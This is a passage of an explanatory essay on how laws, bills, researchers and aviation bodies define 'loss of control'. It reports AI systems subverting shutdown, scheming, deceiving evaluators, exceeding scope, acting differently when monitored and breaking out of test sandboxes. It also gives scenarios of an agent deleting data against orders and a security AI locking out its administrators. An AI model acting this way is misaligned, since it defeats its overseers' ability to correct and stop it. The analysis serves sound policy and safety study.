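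New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California's 15 days. They require a report within 72 hours of the developer learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer must decide within those 72 hours what counts as losing control of a model, and may have to report even if it is not sure that this happened. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

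### The seven alternatives in the Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers who refused to take part could not release their systems and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

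The programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents begins with a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system does any one of the following:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming by human designers or operators
2. deviates from rules they have established
3. alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
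4. operates beyond the scope they intended
5. pursues goals different from those they intended
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Developers would have to take the tests, but failing them would not by itself keep a model off the market. For now, the definition would only determine what the government measures. It could matter more later, because the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements based on the test results.

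All seven alternatives describe what an AI system does, so the definition leaves out passive loss of control, such as when a government lets an obedient system make its decisions and forgets how to make them itself. The definition is otherwise very broad. Most of the alternatives overlap, since a system that breaks its designers' rules nearly always also disobeys its instructions.

The definition refers to "designers or operators" but does not establish which takes priority when they disagree. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for malware that its designers have forbidden it to write. If the chatbot refuses, it behaves contrary to an operator's instruction, and if it complies, it deviates from the designers' rules. Either response is a loss-of-control scenario if "operators" includes ordinary users, which the bill leaves unclear. The senators are unlikely to have intended this, and a tester would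 presumably give priority to the designers' rules.

### Harmful to humanity

How broad the definition is depends mostly on whether the closing words, "harmful to humanity", limit all seven alternatives or only the one about unpredictable behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent is told to fix one bug and leave the configuration files alone, but it edits one of them anyway. Its user notices, restores the file a minute later and carries on working. If the bill's harm condition applies only to unpredictable behaviour, the edit was a loss-of-control scenario on three separate grounds, because the agent went against its instructions, broke a rule and exceeded its intended scope. A fourth ground applies if the file contained a safety constraint. If the harm condition applies to all seven alternatives, the edit was not a loss-of-control scenario, because it did no harm.

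The layout favours the first reading. Each alternative is a separate lettered item, and the words about harm are inside the last one. Drafters who want a condition to apply to a whole list usually put it before the list or on its own line after it. American courts also tend to read a condition at the end of a list as applying only to the last item, unless the context suggests otherwise.

The context gives some support to a narrower reading. "Otherwise" can suggest that the six earlier alternatives are examples of the same harmful unpredictability. The list of adverse incidents also puts loss-of-control scenarios beside weaponisation by a foreign adversary and threats to critical infrastructure, which are much more serious than an edited configuration file. The same list has a separate entry for "scheming behavior", which includes deceiving people by trying to subvert shutdown mechanisms and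 requires no harm. Much of that entry would be redundant if subverting a shutdown mechanism already counted as a loss-of-control scenario without harm.

These arguments are weaker than the one based on the bill's layout. Redundancy proves little because the bill's alternatives already overlap so much, and "otherwise" may only mean "in some other way". The first reading is better, and under it the coding agent's edit is a loss-of-control scenario.

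Neither reading would serve the testing programme well. Under the first, every current model would eventually enter a loss-of-control scenario in ordinary use, so testers could not use the overall likelihood to tell a dangerous model from a careless one. Under the second, testers would have to estimate harm to "humanity", but the bill does not specify how many people must be harmed, so a single death in a hospital might not qualify. The Department of Energy could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing a separate rate for each alternative, since it is useful to know that a model often subverts shutdown mechanisms, regardless of its record with configuration files.

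### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress in July. The bill takes its list of critical safety incidents from the state laws but shortens the item on loss of control to "Loss of control of such model", which does not require that anyone be hurt. It defines 22 terms, but not loss of control. It also requires the official in charge to write criteria for two other terms, "substantial modification" and "material modification", within 180 days, but does not require criteria for loss of control.

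In California, the coding agent's edit is not reportable under any definition of loss of control, because it injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no injury condition and does not define loss of control, so whether the edit is reportable depends entirely on what the phrase means. The word "critical" suggests that so small a lapse is not covered, but that is a weak basis for a legal duty.

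Escapes from test environments are a more serious case. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author says they have no legal training, reads the clause as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The bill's wording supports this reading more strongly than the post's modest tone suggests. The item on deception is the only one in the bill's list that excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. The drafters therefore knew how to exempt tests, but the item on loss of control has no such exclusion.

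By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to the bill text quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill also addresses control more directly, by requiring companies to keep the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An inspector can check whether a company has a working off switch without waiting for an incident or deciding how to classify it.

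The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, did not require actual harm for a critical safety incident either, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. That month the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that a proposed federal framework relied on definitions and measurements that did not exist. It gave loss of control as an example, because there is no agreed test for it. It drew a comparison with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Dropping the harm condition strengthens the institute's objection, because death and injury are the parts of the state clause that a company can recognise without having to define control.

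By early December, three proposals led the debate in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues quote no definition of loss of control from any of them, and the powers they describe do not depend on one.

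The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing loss of control. It would let the government require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Both provisions can be applied without deciding when control has been lost. An official can set a level of oversight in advance and check whether a company maintains it, and a court can ask whether anyone intended the action. The test of intent resembles the Hawley and Blumenthal alternatives about intended scope and intended goals, but it applies only if the action harmed someone.

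Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that also uses California's wording. It would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that a model's escape from its developer's control would be grounds for this only if it created a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The same threshold would apply to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

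| Text | What triggers the main duty or power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, among other incidents | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Building a system above the training threshold | Not passed by either chamber |
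| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Loss of control, with or without harm, among other incidents | Not passed; Trahan has proposed a revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside structured testing | In a House committee in late November |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, which needs prior approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government safety standards, or unacceptable danger | Discussion draft |

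The starting date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the one for New York comes from the trade publication The Paypers. Bill trackers disagree about the Risk Evaluation Act's progress. wtfvote.us lists its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action, while The Lobby News records hearings in the Homeland Security Committee. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

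### Reporting without a test of recovery

None of the three state laws, the Risk Evaluation Act or the FRONTIER Act as introduced requires that control be hard to regain. The state laws attach their duty to harm, and the Risk Evaluation Act defines its scenarios mainly by conduct. Only the FRONTIER Act ties "loss of control" to neither harm nor conduct, but a developer would still have to infer a recovery condition from the word "loss" alone.

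The state laws and the International AI Safety Report can therefore give opposite results. A harmless AI system that nobody can eradicate is a loss of control under both editions of the report, but developers in California need not report it unless the system escaped by deceiving them. The warehouse robot that broke a worker's wrist is not a loss of control under either edition, but its developer may well have to report one under state law, even though it lasted only a few seconds.

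This probably has more to do with the practical requirements of incident reporting than with any theory of control. A company can find out within 72 hours whether somebody was hurt or whether a model acted against instructions. It usually cannot find out in that time whether control is permanently lost, and if it is, a report to the Office of Emergency Services comes too late to help much.

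## Whether loss of control requires superintelligence

Most of the American laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but their clauses on loss of control do not require a model to be smarter than people. In public debate, people often assume that loss of control does require this. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the British government how it was keeping advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Hansard's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records that he then opened the debate by calling the advent of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, whereas the MI5 warning mentions autonomy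 but no level of intelligence.

Many researchers expect people to lose control to AI that is more capable than they are, but few define "loss of control" as requiring such AI. Definitions written for emergency planners and security officials leave that requirement out.

### Part of the meaning or the likeliest cause

Stix and colleagues surveyed definitions of loss of control and found disagreement over how capable the AI has to be. In their classification, Hendrycks and Bourgon appear to expect loss of control once AI becomes more intelligent than humans, while Pavel and colleagues (2025) and Barnett and Scher (2025) refer explicitly to superintelligence. The classification does not separate definitions of loss of control from forecasts of when it would happen. Someone who believes that only a superintelligence would ever escape human control could still apply the term "loss of control"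 to any machine that escaped.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) introduce rogue AIs, one of their four sources of catastrophe, by writing that "we might lose control over AIs as they become more intelligent than we are". Under another source, the AI race, they describe companies and armies that cede control to AI because their rivals do, and automated warfare in which accidents escalate before anyone can intervene. Neither case requires an AI that is smarter than its users, so superior intelligence is part of their account of rogue AIs but not of every way people could lose control.

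Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closer to setting a threshold. MIRI expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued to a U.S. Senate forum that people should expect to "lose control of the future" to very capable AI. His phrase refers to control of the future rather than of a particular machine. A program can escape its makers without being very clever, but an AI would presumably have to outcompete humanity to take control of the future.

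In a strategy update a month later, MIRI expected extinction to result from "loss of control to smarter-than-human AI systems". The adjective "smarter-than-human" would be redundant if people could, by definition, lose control only to such systems, so it probably specifies which systems worry Bourgon. This is weak evidence, since people often use redundant words.

Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They consider a halt the best way to reduce loss of control risk "from misaligned advanced AI systems". This phrase identifies the systems as the source of the risk but doesn't specify how capable they must be. Stix and colleagues likewise write only that Barnett, Scher and Pavel refer to superintelligence when describing the risk, not that they define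 it that way.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the clearest separation, dividing a scenario of "sudden loss of control" into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is its creation of bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Superintelligence therefore makes the event possible. The AI need not intend the outcome, but it must be competent enough to make and carry out plans that lead to it.

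*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns of an irreversible loss of human control over "agentic AI" through technical failures, corner cutting or malicious use. Despite its title, the paper does not set superintelligence as a threshold for this loss, because an agent is a system that acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, whether it does so well or badly.

### Capable enough to escape

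Some definitions set a threshold based on what the AI manages to do rather than how it compares with people. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy report by Harris and colleagues, defines loss of control as a failure in which a future AI system might become "so capable that it escapes all human efforts" to limit its effects, as Stix and colleagues quote it. Capability is part of this definition because the system must escape as a result of being so capable. The definition would not cover a system that escaped because a technician left it unsecured.

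The level of capability that counts as "so capable" depends on how hard people try to contain the system. It might take a superintelligence to overcome a well-prepared government, but a much weaker system might be enough if the government has no plan. Nobody can confirm in advance that a system meets this threshold, and the same is true of the "impossible" threshold in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

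*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a definition that requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". One of his examples shows how little capability that can mean. Social media algorithms choose what people see, usually to get as many clicks as possible. Russell argues that they learn what users like and also learn to manipulate users into becoming more predictable, because predictable people are easier to get clicks from. He thinks this may contribute to polarisation and extremism. The algorithms are not intelligent in any ordinary sense and do not know that people exist. Russell uses them to show what goes wrong when a machine pursues a fixed objective, and he fears the same mechanism in more capable machines. He does not say that humanity has lost control of the social media algorithms.

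Other writers sometimes add superintelligence to Russell's argument. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes his remark that the danger lies in an AI's competence, not malevolence, then restates it as a point about "a superintelligent system optimizing for the wrong objective". Competence is a matter of degree, so the remark also applies to systems that are competent but not superintelligent.

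The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the causes of loss of control. This standard is also relative, since a system could have these capabilities without being better at them than the best humans, just as a prisoner can escape without being cleverer than all the guards.

### Definitions without a capability threshold

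In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control scenarios as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under this definition, the AI must be autonomous and general-purpose, but it does not have to exceed human intelligence. The definition excludes trivial failures because the consequences must be potentially catastrophic.

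Leaving capability out of the definition had a practical advantage, whether or not that was their reason for doing so. They report no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, so a definition that listed them would have been open to the same disagreement. They also recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition, so they did not regard their own as final.

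In a study for policymakers and national security officials, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert undesired and unintended outcomes. They cover only large language models and the agents built on them, and exclude artificial general intelligence because researchers have not agreed on what it is.

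A definition based on "authorized constraints" compares an AI's actions with what it was allowed to do, rather than its intelligence with a human's. An investigator can check what was allowed in a log of permissions. But the definition misses damage that an AI does within its permissions. If a bank authorises an agent to move any sum without approval and the agent empties an account by mistake, then arguably the agent stayed within its authorised constraints and the bank was wrong to set them so wide.

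The second half of the definition varies within the paper. In the executive summary, operators must be unable to revert "outcomes", while in the introduction they must be unable to return the system to a previous safe state. Suppose an agent deletes a small firm's only customer database after the owner told it to change nothing. This meets the first wording because nobody can recover the records, but it does not meet the second if the owner can reset the agent in a minute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the paper, published the same month, mentions neither kind of reversal. None of these wordings requires an intelligent agent, since a badly written script could also delete the database.

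The same paper lists seven indicators that could signal progress towards loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that researchers or users have already observed all seven. In February 2026, some months before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, they nevertheless said that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. The two claims are compatible because an operator who observes deception may still be able to stop it. Under their definition, control is lost when the operator cannot stop the system, regardless of how intelligent the system is.

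*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has the broadest definition of the group. Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the entry, found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese literature and so began with the ordinary meaning of control. Li also drew on a Chinese governance framework's scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control.

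Li defines an AI system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, and read literally, the first covers a translation program that gets a sentence wrong. The entry also includes extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even though the AI may obey perfectly. In that case, the authorities lose control over dangerous knowledge, and the AI only supplies it.

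Li suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to determine when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular action only if there is proof that it directly ordered that action. A company that builds and runs an AI agent would normally have overall control of it, but would lack effective control over any step the agent chose for itself. Because people use agents to avoid ordering each step, companies would fail the stricter test even with quite ordinary software. The test is therefore a poor guide to danger, but it shows how far control can weaken before intelligence becomes an issue.

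*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes an older definition, under which a loss of "local control" occurs when the people legally responsible for operating and supervising an AI system can no longer control it. This definition depends only on who has lost control, so a thief with a copied model is enough to cause such a loss, whatever the model can do.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, approaches loss of control through scheming. In a summary of findings from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes scheming as AI agents covertly pursuing harmful or misaligned goals. In March 2026 the centre counted nearly 700 incidents related to scheming with existing systems. If scheming were enough for loss of control, loss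 of control would already have happened hundreds of times. It seems better to treat these incidents as warnings, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do, because a system can pursue a hidden goal while its operators can still correct it.

### What companies test for

AI companies need something they can measure before they release a model, so their safety frameworks name abilities and tendencies well short of superintelligence. Chin and colleagues describe several of these frameworks. Meta's 2026 framework covers failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems. Its examples of capabilities that could enable such failures are doing AI research autonomously, noticing evaluations and monitors, and behaving differently when monitored.

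Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers misaligned models that could undermine human control. Under its 2024 framework, the Korean company NAVER reviews its models' capabilities at regular intervals and whenever performance improves substantially. xAI's 2025 framework lists loss of control and malicious use as its two main categories of risk, but measures propensities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Propensities are what a model tends to do rather than how well it can do it, so even a weak model can be very sycophantic. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI has treated loss of control as one of the societal impacts in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

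These companies' frameworks list warning signs, which does not imply that the companies define loss of control as something current models can cause. A model can recognise that it is being evaluated, for example, without having escaped human control. Someone who thinks only a superintelligence could escape human control might choose much the same list, since a model that does AI research by itself could help to build one. A test for superintelligence itself would give little early warning, because it would first be positive when the danger had already arrived.

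### The case for a threshold

The idea of losing control to a superior machine predates all of these definitions. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass every human in every intellectual activity and design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

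Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has given a reason to see a difference in kind here. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, more intelligent beings do not usually stay under the control of less intelligent ones. He compares humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it will not want to kill them when it is grown.

The comparison explains why someone might reserve the phrase "loss of control" for superior AI. People who lose control of a weaker system keep an advantage over it. They have time to study its mistakes, set traps for it and try again after a failure. If the system is better than they are at all of this, it may learn more from each attempt than they do. A threshold limits the phrase to cases in which people could not regain control, and keeps it from losing its force through repeated false alarms about misbehaving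 chatbots. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", but they do not respond with a threshold.

It is hard to say whether an AI system is superintelligent, because intelligence is not a single quantity. A system might be far better than people at finding software flaws but easy to fool about its surroundings. Whether it qualified would depend on which abilities one counted. Measurement is also least reliable in the most important cases, because a system that deceives its evaluators can hide what it is able to do.

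### The case against a threshold

A system with modest abilities can do great damage if people have given it enough access. Capability is only one part of what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions, opportunities to act and capabilities to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

Stix and colleagues attribute loss of control either to misalignment or to what they call a pure malfunction, an unforeseen error in a system whose goals are fine. Their example is a rare string of characters that early GPT models could not process. When users asked what the string referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". A fault like this has nothing to do with superior intelligence, and it could be serious in a system that ran a power grid. Stix and colleagues still have "sufficiently advanced" future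 systems in mind, so they keep a standard of capability, though a relative one like Russell's.

They reproduce a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) that shows how much harm an AI can do through its access to other systems. An AI for cybersecurity works so well that every sector adopts it. It begins to pursue perfect security, treats human delays as a risk, locks out administrators and interprets attempts to shut it down as attacks. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People struggle to remove the AI because it is embedded in firmware (the software built into devices) and in backups. It does all this without outwitting anyone or being aware that it is damaging what it protects.

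In another scenario, by Critch and Russell (2023), a "production web" of automated businesses keeps running, and humanity has to decide together when and how to physically stop it. In the best case, people shut it down and then face decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. This requires no single powerful system; each part of the web could be ordinary. People lose control because nobody runs the whole web and too many people depend on it.

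*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also lists dependence as the first cause of loss of control, despite its title. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its statement that militaries and companies may "grow so dependent on automation that humans no longer have meaningful control". They call this loss of control *to* AI, in which people surrender control or cannot resist losing it. They distinguish it from loss of control *of* AI, in which a system bypasses its safeguards.

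They illustrate both with the Soviet Union. Its citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party. The resulting system developed behaviour that none of its creators fully controlled, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake. The system was made of people and was no more intelligent than they were. It is a weaker precedent for permanent loss, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, though only after about seven decades.

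These cases weaken the argument for an intelligence threshold even if "loss of control" is reserved for situations in which people cannot regain control, because the production web fits that description at least as well as a clever machine on an isolated computer. A definition can require that control be hard to regain without mentioning intelligence, as both editions of the International AI Safety Report do. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can lose control "far below the level of superintelligence", though they mean something different by control.

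### Capability and recoverability

Other things being equal, control over a more capable system is harder to regain because the system can hide better, copy itself to more places and anticipate what its pursuers will do. But recovery also depends on timing and preparation, which usually differ from case to case. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher's shutdown controls are an example of preparation.

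The two questions can therefore have different answers in the same case:

| | Control easy to regain | Control ruinously costly or impossible to regain |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people | A superintelligence misreads an order and stops when told to | A superintelligence resists and defeats every countermeasure |
| AI no more capable than people | An agent edits the wrong file and its user restores it | A web of ordinary automated businesses that nobody can afford to switch off |

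A definition that required only superintelligence would include the top row, and one that required only irrecoverability would include the right-hand column. Both would include the resisting superintelligence and exclude the edited file. The first would also include the superintelligence that stops when told to, which hardly anyone would call a loss of control. The second would leave that case out but include the web of businesses, which many people would call a loss of control.

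Published definitions combine the two conditions in different ways. Stix and colleagues treat them as separate axes and find that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside set a high bar on both, since they also suggest that there would be no clear path back. The Gladstone Action Plan merges them, because nobody has regained control over a system that escapes all human efforts to contain it. The EU's Code of Practice requires neither. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warn of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They call the systems autonomous but make no claim about their intelligence, and the word "irreversible" would be redundant if every loss of control were irreversible by definition.

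Anyone confident that people could always regain control of a weaker system will expect a definition that requires superintelligence to cover the same events as one that requires the loss of control to be irreversible. That expectation could be wrong if people depend heavily on weaker systems.

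## Loss of control in aviation

In aviation, "loss of control in flight" (LOC-I) is a category of accidents and incidents in which pilots can no longer make an aircraft fly as they intend. The loss need not be permanent to meet the standard definition, and pilots train to regain control. For drones, the phrase also means that the remote pilot can no longer command the aircraft, even if it is still flying as programmed.

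The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* lists loss of control in flight (LOC-I) among the accident types that have historically killed the most people and are the focus of the agency's safety work.

### The LOC-I category

ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) set up a joint team to give accident databases a common vocabulary. The team's members come from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigation boards. Its *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) lists 36 categories, and analysts can put one event in several of them.

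The list defines LOC-I as "Loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight". The grammar is faulty, and the word "or" seems to make any deviation count as a loss of control. Under that reading, an airliner that climbed 300 feet above its assigned altitude before the crew noticed would have suffered one.

The rest of the entry rules this out. It describes loss of control in flight as "an extreme manifestation of a deviation from intended flightpath" and adds that the phrase may cover only some unintended deviations. The usage notes reserve the category for flights in which the crew lost control. Missed altitudes and wrong turns belong under navigation errors, and turbulence and wind shear have their own categories. Deviation is therefore the broader idea, but the entry does not specify how far an aircraft has to deviate to count as loss of control.

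Under the notes, all stalls count as loss of control. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Oscillations that a pilot's own corrections make worse also count, as does a loss of control that starts with a deliberate manoeuvre, such as stall practice.

A crash is neither necessary nor sufficient for an event to count as loss of control in flight (LOC-I). If a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain hidden by cloud, analysts record "controlled flight into terrain", because the aircraft went where the pilots steered it. They record a pilot's suicide as a security event. LOC-I includes incidents as well as accidents, and CAST/ICAO generally distinguish the two only by the degree of injury or damage. If an aircraft stalls at high altitude and the crew recovers without harm to anyone,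 the event can still be a LOC-I incident.

### When a component fails first

When a loss of control is "a direct result" of a component failure, analysts record only the failure, but if control is lost after a less severe failure, they record both the failure and the loss of control.

If the linkage to the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, breaks in flight and the aircraft dives, the pilots have lost control in the ordinary sense, but the event is classified only as a component failure. An aircraft with two engines can still fly if one fails, and pilots practise for this. If the crew then lets the speed fall until the aircraft stalls, the event is classified as both a component failure and a loss of control.

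A Birgenair flight of February 1996 probably belongs in both. *Aircraft Loss of Control*, a NASA briefing (Belcastro, 2015), describes the accident. Ground staff had left the aircraft's pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, uncovered for three or four days, and one of them was possibly blocked. The captain's instrument showed 350 knots when the aircraft was flying at about 220. The autopilot relied on the false reading, so it raised the nose and slowed the aircraft. The crew received a warning that they were flying too fast, then another that they were about to stall. They understood the problem too late and did not carry out the recovery procedure, and all 189 people on board died. The false reading misled the crew and the autopilot, but it did not make the aircraft uncontrollable.

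Where to draw the line between a direct result and a less severe failure is a matter of judgement, and the choice affects the statistics. *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis*, by Belcastro and Foster, uses a broader definition than the CAST/ICAO rule and includes failures that impaired control of the aircraft. It covers 126 accidents from 1979 to 2009, which killed 6,087 people. In 42 of the accidents, a third of the total, the first thing to go wrong was a system fault, failure or error. Some of these would not count as LOC-I under the CAST/ICAO rule.

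### Wilborn and Foster's five envelopes

Pilots usually report a loss of control when an aircraft does not respond as they expect, so an experienced pilot and a novice may disagree about the same flight. In *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues see this as a reason to define loss of control in measurable terms. J. E. Wilborn of Boeing and John Foster of NASA had proposed such a definition in 2004, based on 24 sets of flight data that CAST compiled on losses of control.

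Their criterion uses five "envelopes", each a region on a graph of two quantities. The edges of each region mark the limits of normal flight, which here includes the emergencies that flight manuals cover.

| Envelope | Quantities compared |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle of attack and sideslip (how far the aircraft is moving sideways through the air) |
| Unusual attitude | Bank angle and pitch angle |
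| Structural integrity | Load on the aircraft, in multiples of gravity, and airspeed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Where the nose is heading and how far the pilot has moved the pitch control |
| Dynamic roll control | Where the bank is heading and how far the pilot has moved the roll control |

The two dynamic envelopes use a projection of the aircraft's motion one second ahead. If the nose is 5 degrees above the horizon and rising by 4 degrees per second, the dynamic pitch attitude is 9 degrees. Comparing this figure with the pilot's input shows whether the aircraft is moving with the controls or against them.

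*Loss of Control in Flight*, by Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, quotes Wilborn and Foster's rule, which classifies a manoeuvre by how many envelopes it exceeds. Normal manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, usually exceed no more than one. A manoeuvre that exceeds two is borderline, and one that exceeds three or more is a loss of control. Wilborn and Foster drew this threshold from 24 cases and called it "a good working definition".

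In a hypothetical case, a rudder fault pushes an airliner's nose sideways until the sideslip reaches 15 degrees. The criterion divides this angle by the sideslip the aircraft would have in the strongest crosswind its makers have demonstrated for take-off or landing. If that sideslip is 12 degrees, the result is 1.25, which is outside the first envelope because it is above 1.

The aircraft then rolls to a 60-degree bank and its nose drops to 20 degrees below the horizon. The unusual attitude envelope allows a bank of up to 45 degrees either way and a pitch between 10 degrees down and 25 degrees up, so the aircraft has exceeded a second envelope.

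In the dive it gathers speed. With the flaps up, the criterion scales airspeed as follows:

normalised airspeed = (airspeed − stall-warning speed) ÷ (maximum operating speed − stall-warning speed)

If the stall warning sounds at 200 knots and the maximum operating speed is 340 knots, an airspeed of 354 knots gives (354 − 200) ÷ (340 − 200), or 1.1, which exceeds the structural integrity envelope. On these three envelopes alone, the flight went from normal to borderline to loss of control, and an investigator can read the time of each step from the flight recorder. Including the two dynamic envelopes could only raise the count. If the crew had levelled the wings and raised the nose before the aircraft passed 340 knots, the count on the first three would have stopped at two.

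In 11 of the 24 data sets, the trouble began with a stall, and in six with a roll caused by sideslip. The method classifies flights, but Kwatny and colleagues object that its envelopes do not show why an aircraft departs from controlled flight or how ice and damage make this more likely. Bromfield and Landry (2019), in *Loss of Control In Flight (LOC-I)*, add that all the measurements are outcomes and are therefore of little use for choosing a safety measure.

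Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield had six experienced pilots fly four scenarios in a simulator, including an engine failure and an aircraft with ice on it. The pilots rated how controllable the aircraft was on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 to 10, where 10 means that control is lost. Their ratings tended to rise with the number of envelopes exceeded, but the relationship was only weak to moderate. The sample is too small to prove the criterion wrong, but the result suggests that what pilots experience as loss of control differs partly from what engineers record as loss of control.

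### Upset

Bromfield and Landry quote the generally accepted definition of an upset: an aircraft "unintentionally exceeding the parameters normally experienced in line operations or training". Line operations are ordinary airline flights. The customary thresholds, which are also the limits of the unusual attitude envelope, are a pitch of more than 25 degrees nose up or more than 10 degrees nose down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees. An aircraft within these limits can still be in an upset if its speed is wrong for the conditions.

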